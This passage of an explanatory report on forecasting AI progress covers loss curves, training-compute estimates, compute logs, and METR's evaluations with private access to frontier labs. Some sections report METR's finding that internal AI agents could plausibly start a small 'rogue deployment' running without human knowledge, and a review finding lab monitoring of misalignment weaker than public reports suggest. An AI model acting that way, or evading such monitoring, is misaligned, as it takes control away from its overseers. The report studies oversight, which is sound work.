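| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126 and 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 129 and 147 | 18 |
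| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 138 and 159 | 21 |

In each pair, only the later model reasons before answering, so the gains include the one-off jump that came with reasoning models. Even so, the gains are very large for models with nearly the same loss. A forecaster who had only OpenAI's loss curve would have concluded in late 2025 that the company had hardly progressed since GPT-4.

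Loss is just as unreliable a guide to when capabilities will improve. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's ECI scores began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while its loss was nearly flat. In 2026 its loss fell sharply, but its ECI scores kept rising at about the same rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored about eight points more than GPT-5.2 had in December 2025. This works out to 13 or 14 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI gives for the best reasoning models since September 2024.

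METR found the second mismatch surprising because it thinks a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. It tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would explain both mismatches. OpenAI's models could have become much better at using long outputs in 2024 and 2025, with little help from pretraining, and then gained more from pretraining in 2026. RL may also not yet have brought out everything the new base models can do, in which case the index will rise faster later. These explanations imply different forecasts for 2027, and forecasters cannot use the published losses to distinguish between them.

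### How much of the progress does loss capture?

Ivanov tried to measure how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose base models were also public. They ranged from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text written after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of the form

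ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The yearly gain at constant loss, c, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Gains at constant loss therefore made up about 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%), and came mostly from better training after pretraining. The rest of the progress came with lower loss.

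The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores, which shows that loss is very informative once the forecaster also knows the date. But Ivanov fitted it to existing models and did not test it on later ones. Loss and release date also tend to move together, so 19 models is a small sample for separating their effects. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

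Ivanov acknowledges that it is far from certain his result applies to closed models. OpenAI's history suggests that the share can vary a lot. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the company gained almost ten points a year with little change in loss, which is above the top of Ivanov's interval. Reasoning models arrived during that period, and his sample doesn't capture their arrival because it contains only reasoning models. His estimate is probably the better guide to an ordinary year, but OpenAI's record suggests that such gains can be larger in some years.

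The estimate predicts that a frontier developer will gain about seven points on the index even if its loss has not changed for a year, and roughly twice that if its loss has fallen at the usual speed. It would predict a much larger gain after a fall as steep as OpenAI's in 2026, but OpenAI's scores up to July did not show one. Either the estimate does not hold for such rapid changes or the gain is still to come.

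### Which forecasts can use loss?

Loss is most useful for predicting a developer's next base model when the models compared belong to one series and are measured on the same text. The developer knows the new model's loss months before release. Outsiders could benefit from that lead time if developers reported losses on a fixed schedule. A curve published once, mostly covering models already released, only gives outsiders a better record of past models.

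Loss can also reveal a change in pretraining that benchmarks do not yet show. The 2026 drop in loss was a good reason to widen the range of forecasts for 2027, even though its cause is uncertain. To forecast the time horizon or a particular skill from that drop, a forecaster would also need the score curves from RL training and early test results for the same model.

The link between loss and ability could also weaken. If a developer trained its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, the loss on the next token would no longer measure what training is improving. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be very capable.

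They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the most important capability that forecasters are trying to predict could arrive without any improvement in pretraining loss.

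## What would compute records add?

Compute records would help forecasters tell whether a company trained a bigger model or found a better way to train one, which they can't tell from loss figures alone. The difference matters because outsiders can partly track the chips, power and money that bigger training runs need, but may see no sign of a better method. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their closed models, so forecasters have to estimate it.

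### How outsiders estimate training compute

One method counts the arithmetic that pretraining requires:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model multiplies every parameter, or weight, by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more per weight. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. The formula leaves out the additional compute used for RL.

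This works well for open-weight models if the developer publishes both numbers. For closed models both are usually secret, so forecasters often start from the hardware instead:

compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time.

A chip's speed is the number of operations it can theoretically do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. If 100,000 chips, each with a speed of 10^15 operations per second, run at 35% utilisation for 90 days, they do about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

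Errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose each of the four could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all the errors pushed the estimate the same way, it would be off by a factor of 1.5^4, or about five, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^27. Independent errors partly cancel out, which reduces the likely factor to about 1.5^√4, or 2.25, but that still leaves a range of 1.2 × 10^26 to 6.1 × 10^26.

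A forecaster who knows which chip the developer used may still not know how fast it ran. Nvidia's H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers but half as many with the more precise 16-bit numbers. A wrong guess about the number format therefore doubles or halves the estimate.

Outsiders are better at estimating how many chips a company has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales and the power each type of chip draws. It allowed for rounding, for the delay between sale and use, and for a 10% chance that the figure included cooling and other overheads. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported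 cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

These figures cover everything the company does with its chips. To estimate the compute used to train one model, a forecaster must also guess how many of the chips the company used and for how long, and there is seldom public evidence about either.

### Anthropic's statement about its models

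Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of how much compute a model used. They got a chance on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he explained how he would revise the guess. His original and new inputs fit the first formula closely.

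| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute, by the first formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov cut the model's size by only about 30%, but the estimate fell by a factor of four, partly because he assumed a fixed number of tokens per parameter. An error in the size therefore affects the estimate twice, through the parameters and through the tokens. He also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers and halved the hardware to the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Training on those chips at 35% utilisation would take about 96 days, which is plausible. But he chose the new guess to fit Anthropic's statement, so it is not independent evidence.

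The statement could also be true if some runs were much larger, because "most" refers to the number of models, and smaller, cheaper models count as much as the flagships. Nesov thinks the limit probably applies to Opus 4.5 through 4.8 and possibly to Opus 5, but that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could have used more. The statement doesn't cover Anthropic's unreleased models.

One model's compute is also hard to define. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. A total for Opus 4.8 could include or leave out the compute used to train Mythos 5. A compute record would need a rule for such cases, because otherwise a developer could report little compute for a model that depended on a very large model.

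Outsiders who infer a model's training compute from the size of its developer's chip fleet could overestimate it. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, a million H100s could do about 2.7 × 10^27 16-bit operations, and 10^26 is less than 4% of that. Anyone who assumed that a third of the chips spent those 90 days on a single run would have overestimated its compute at least ninefold. The great majority of the chips' time must go to something other than the final training run of any one of these models.

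### How the error distorts a forecast

A threefold error in one model's compute hardly matters to a forecaster who only wants to know what that model can do, because they can test it. It matters a lot for explaining progress. Effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, grows as the product of two factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency.

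Forecasters can estimate the left-hand side from capability scores, and they can estimate the first term on the right, physical compute, from hardware. They calculate algorithmic efficiency as the remainder, so any error in the physical compute estimate carries over directly to the efficiency estimate.

Suppose effective compute grew 24-fold in a year. Efficiency grew sixfold if physical compute grew fourfold, but 18-fold if physical compute grew by only a third. Both cases would produce the same capability scores but lead to different forecasts.

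| | Physical compute grew fourfold | Physical compute grew by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 6× | 18× |
| Share of progress due to efficiency (on a log scale) | 56% | 91% |
| Effective compute next year if training runs stay the same size | 6× | 18× |
| Effective compute next year if training runs grow fourfold | 24× | 72× |

In the second case, a shortage of chips would slow progress much less, at least at first, and a return to larger runs would greatly speed it up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which is between the two columns.

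The error has to change over time to have this effect. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute threefold, their figure for growth would still be correct. But there is good reason to think the error has grown, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute of frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and extending that trend would have been natural. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that money may have gone to experiments and customers, but a forecaster could easily have taken the increase as confirmation that Anthropic's training runs were still growing at the old rate.

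The fourfold and sixfold figures in the first column are close to published estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a scale much like the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The scale needs no assumptions about how capability depends on compute, but turning it into an efficiency figure requires knowing how much compute the models used. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute of recent closed models, efficiency estimates that rely on those models will be too low.

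Researchers can avoid the problem by training the models themselves. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they made training roughly 44 times more efficient, or 1.9 times a year.

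Sixfold a year would compound to about 47,000 times over the same six years. The gap is enormous, but the two studies measured different things. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining and at published methods. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than Anthropic's 10^26. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small experiments don't measure that benefit. However, their figure for data may be too high for frontier models, because small models benefit more from carefully chosen text.

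So 1.9 is probably too low for the frontier, while the sixfold estimate is only as reliable as the compute figures behind it. Developers could settle the question for pretraining with numbers they already have. A forecaster would fit the usual scaling curve to one generation of models, use it to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach a new model's loss, and divide that by the compute the new model used. In the earlier example, where ten times the compute cut the loss from 0.90 to 0.78, a new model that reached 0.78 with only twice the compute would show a fivefold gain in efficiency.

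Private compute records also helped METR narrow down the causes of Anthropic's acceleration. Without them, a sudden increase in the size of training runs would have been an obvious alternative explanation to AI assistance. According to Lorica, METR tentatively put the contribution of AI assistance at about 80%. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

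### What logs hold that a total does not

A single compute total for each model would correct the efficiency estimates, but it would not show how developers used the rest of their chips. Developers also use chips to run experiments, make training data and serve customers, and the share for each use can change quickly. If a company's total compute grew fourfold in a year while the share for research fell from 66% to 33%, its research compute would only double.

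In September 2026, Anthropic published a first look at this kind of record in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The same figures every month would be much more useful, because one week is too short to show a trend and an unusually large run could distort its figures.

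Anthropic measured AI's share of the work separately. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
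4. A separate Claude model graded the result on Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A forecaster cannot tell from two points whether this series follows an S-shaped curve. Such a curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach about 92% in February 2027, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. A Claude model did the grading, so the result also depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution. Human checks on a random sample of tasks would help.

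Compute logs could provide firmer evidence because they record compute use as it happens. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer keep a database covering all its compute. Each entry would give the chip type, the time, the chip-hours used and details specific to the kind of work.

| Work | What else the log would record |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs it started in turn |
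| Serving customers | The account, model, number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
| Staff and agents using models inside the company | The account, model, number of tokens, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the number of tokens, and the work it monitors |

The links between jobs are especially valuable for forecasting. Someone could use them to add up the compute for every research job an AI agent had started, without asking a model to judge who was in charge. They could also add up the compute for the earlier runs that contributed to a finished model, which would help with the problem of Opus 4.8 and Mythos.

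The company would then convert all its chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from other work. It would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would check the disclosure. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, so it counts toward capabilities, for a total of 66%. The rest is idle or goes to safeguards and other research.

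Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, in which companies would agree to move compute away from capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls to 20% of compute and serving customers rises to 51%. Companies would have a strong reason to cheat, for instance by labelling capabilities research as something else or running it on chips outside the scheme. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough for this, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure.

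That number comes from their own argument about a system nobody has run at full scale, so it deserves some scepticism. Forecasters can tolerate much larger errors, though. Guesses about a single training run can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so an audited figure that was off by 20% would still be much better. Developers also have less reason to falsify their logs if no limit depends on them, so the basic method might be good enough for forecasting.

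The public part of the scheme would leave out much of what forecasters want, because it gives percentages rather than the size of each training run. Outsiders could combine the percentages with Epoch's fleet estimates, but the uncertainty about the fleet would remain. For example, if 64% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had worked on capabilities research, that would be the equivalent of 0.8 to 1.4 million H100s. Adding the total chip-hours and the compute of the largest current training run to each disclosure would remove most of this uncertainty, but the size of the largest run would also reveal a good deal to competitors.

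### Is compute losing its value as a predictor?

Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, he considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer that put no limits on its pace of research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz also prefers loss to compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

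OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was unusually large and probably took more compute than o3, but it scored well below o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster who used compute to rank the two models' capabilities would have put them in the wrong order.

Laws that rely on compute have the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, but some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended that regulators use compute only as a first filter, update that filter over time, and combine it with other measures.

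Other researchers still see compute as a key indicator. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls the growth of training runs and total research capacity a crucial ingredient in better capabilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers some direct evidence. It analysed results from thousands of public models to find the best score developers could reliably reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For most tasks this limit stayed stable across model generations, which would make compute a good predictor of the best attainable score.

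The exception, mathematical reasoning, is serious because RL works especially well there. The result may therefore hold mainly for the abilities that forecasters worry about least. The result also comes from public models, while Kaplan was writing about methods that Anthropic keeps secret.

Forecasters can resolve part of the disagreement by separating the compute used for one training run from the compute used by the whole company. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Better algorithms come partly from those experiments, so a company could keep its final training runs small and still depend on rapidly growing total compute to find the methods that make small runs sufficient.

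The size of a single run seems to be losing value for predicting what a model can do, but total research compute probably remains one of the best leading indicators for forecasts a year or more ahead. Developers must order chips and build data centres long before they can use them, and outsiders can observe some of this without permission. For instance, Epoch estimated that one Indiana campus built for Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can compare a company's compute logs with its electricity and cloud bills, but has no such check on a model's reported loss.

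Anthropic's next large training run may show how much physical compute still matters. The company has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov expects a run of about 1.5 × 10^27 operations to begin in January 2027. That would be at least 15 times the compute used for most of the Claude models released in 2026. If Anthropic published the run's compute and loss together, forecasters could see how much of the improvement came from the run's size.

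## What have evaluators learned from access inside the companies?

Outsiders can interpret loss curves and compute totals more easily when they can question the people who produced them. Most published examples of such access come from METR, which evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and did several more assessments in 2026.

| Subject of the assessment | Private evidence | Did METR run internal models? | Companies' control over the text |
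|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside four companies, February to March | Internal models with raw reasoning traces; information on capability, internal use and pace of progress | Yes | Could withhold their own information but not block publication |
| Anthropic's case on automated research, March to April | A supplementary document, including the survey questions, and correspondence with Anthropic | No, the model was already public | Veto and redaction |
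| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | The internal version of a risk report | No | Veto and redaction |
| The pace of Anthropic's research, August to October | Benchmark scores, training metrics, compute and staffing data, interviews | No | Redaction |

METR saw far more of Anthropic's records in the autumn than in the spring, but it no longer ran internal models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received unreleased models to try for its last assessment.

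### Internal models at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI and how quickly their models were improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on this access and information, METR's own tests of public models, and published documents.

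METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

Public evidence could not have supported this conclusion about the models in use at the time. An outsider with an API account might have been testing an older generation of models and could not have seen what work the companies gave their agents or how closely anyone watched them.

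The report is less useful as a forecast. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", but gave no date or number that anyone could check later. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which one was ahead. Nor can they tell whether a fifth company took part and left, because any participant could withdraw without METR announcing it.

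### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for research speedups, all of which Anthropic supplied for the review. It also drew on answers Anthropic gave METR for an earlier review.

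The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer the 16 staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have given the same result whether they all put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

Five people at first gave a higher answer, but after contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey's title and introduction, which mentioned ruling out a dangerous level of capability, might have nudged staff towards low answers.

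METR had more general doubts about such surveys, because its earlier experiments had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work. Answers can also depend heavily on a question's wording. In another METR (2026) survey of AI users, the median participant said that AI had made their work three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the work's value was only 1.4 to 2 times.

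METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. The private material included examples of the model's mistakes, which helped, but METR did not think it was enough.

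Private access revealed flaws in Anthropic's argument, but public evidence provided much of the support for its conclusion. The public evidence took months to arrive, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model, and it would not help a forecaster assess a model still in training. METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

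### Examples withheld from the public

The October review assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were much less confident in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

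The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who have only the public report could not have reached that view, and they still cannot judge whether the examples justify it.

This review was a safety audit, but its reasoning depends on a capability forecast. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, the conclusion no longer holds once models become capable enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Either could make the conclusion fail sooner than expected.

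### How METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's most extensive investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from the use of AI in research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa, the evidence included:

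- benchmark scores for internal models, and the dates when most employees could first use them;
- measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- training compute and headcount;
- data on how staff used AI, and analyses of how much it sped them up;
- forecasts of a future model's results;
- about 15 interviews with staff.

The dates of internal use are especially helpful. METR could use them to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, so that a growing delay before release would not look like a slowdown in progress.

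On 15 October, about nine weeks into the eleven, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

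METR's use of Anthropic's internal systems was still restricted, as Lorica notes, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Halfway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected in September that METR was too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, which could also withdraw the access at any time.

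### How much faster was Anthropic improving its models?

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives the following estimates of the recent rate of improvement. In its overall judgement, METR compares this recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
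|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure with other developers' models has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR considered whether Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

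Private evidence changed the size of the estimate surprisingly little. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's published documentation for one of its Haiku models had already implied a rate of about 1.7 times. Evidence from newer internal models raised it to about 1.9, a difference well within the confidence interval.

The internal models were more useful for showing the shape of the trend. With public models alone, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models' scores ruled out that explanation. This matters for forecasting because a jump adds a fixed amount of progress, while a faster pace keeps adding more.

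Kwa, a METR researcher, had also found signs of acceleration in public data (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa put this figure into several standard economic models. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments also need compute.

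### Why was progress faster?

Outsiders had good reason to suspect that compute was the cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, and he noted that more revenue meant more money for compute. METR could rule out compute as the cause only because it had Anthropic's compute records.

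METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, though it thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its meaning depends on how one divides up the acceleration. A natural method is to use a logarithmic scale:

AI-driven speed-up = (overall speed-up)^(AI's share).

If the overall speed-up is 2 and AI's share is 80%, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. METR was more confident that AI accounted for most of the acceleration than in the exact percentage, so 50% is also worth trying.

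| Overall speed-up | AI-driven speed-up if AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

The results range from a modest boost to a dramatic one, and all of them are compatible with METR's stated uncertainty.

The cause affects forecasts more with each year that passes. Suppose that Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate. Two years from now it will have made four years' worth of progress by the old standard. If better AI instead makes research faster still, so that the pace doubles every year, the total after t years will be

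2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2,

which is about 2.9 years' worth after one year and 8.7 after two.

METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Public data could hardly have supported either finding. Still, evaluators who conduct about a dozen interviews can easily miss a bottleneck that has not yet slowed anyone down, so the first finding is only moderate evidence that research will keep accelerating.

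### The difference between the public and private reports

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was slightly less than two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

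The numbers are nearly the same, but a factor of two is an important threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly coming from AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

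That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace during part of that period without much help from AI, a doubling of the average would fall short of the threshold. To predict when a company will trigger its own safety rules, a forecaster needs the exact baseline as well as the latest estimate.

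### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the November assessment. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In the spring, METR had recommended that Anthropic use algorithmic efficiency as a leading indicator. By November, METR had seen estimates of algorithmic progress, but other forecasters still could not use them.

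The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Several outsiders have compared the overall acceleration with public benchmarks, but outsiders have no similar way to check the 80% attributed to AI or the absence of bottlenecks. Those two findings are especially important for predicting 2027.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Outsiders who could read all the evidence might therefore be almost as uncertain as they are now, though with better reasons.

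The House of Commons committee on business and trade asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. White (2026), replying for the company, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the missing information. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

### Did access make forecasts more accurate?

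The November assessment changed some forecasts. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. Before the assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland and his colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development substantially.

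The assessment surprised other experts too. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who built the password-locked models, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He changed his forecast only slightly because he already believed that progress was accelerating.

At least one outsider, Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reached a similar date by a different method, extrapolating Anthropic's published figures on automation. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. This suggests that a few internal measurements, published regularly, might give forecasters much of what they would learn from METR's investigation. But both forecasts rely on data from Anthropic, so they could share errors.

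It is too early to know whether any of these people became more accurate. A large change in a forecast shows that the forecaster found the new evidence persuasive, but the old forecast could still turn out to be closer to what happens.

METR's cases are also a poor basis for measuring the value of access because they are few, involve different questions, and all include Anthropic. The models became more capable as METR saw more records, so either change might explain its growing concern. Nobody asked a similar team to answer the same questions from public evidence alone.

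The cases show that private evidence can correct specific errors. Without it, METR would not have known about the missing survey answer and could not have ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Nobody has yet shown how often such corrections improve a forecast, or by how much.

### How to test the value of access

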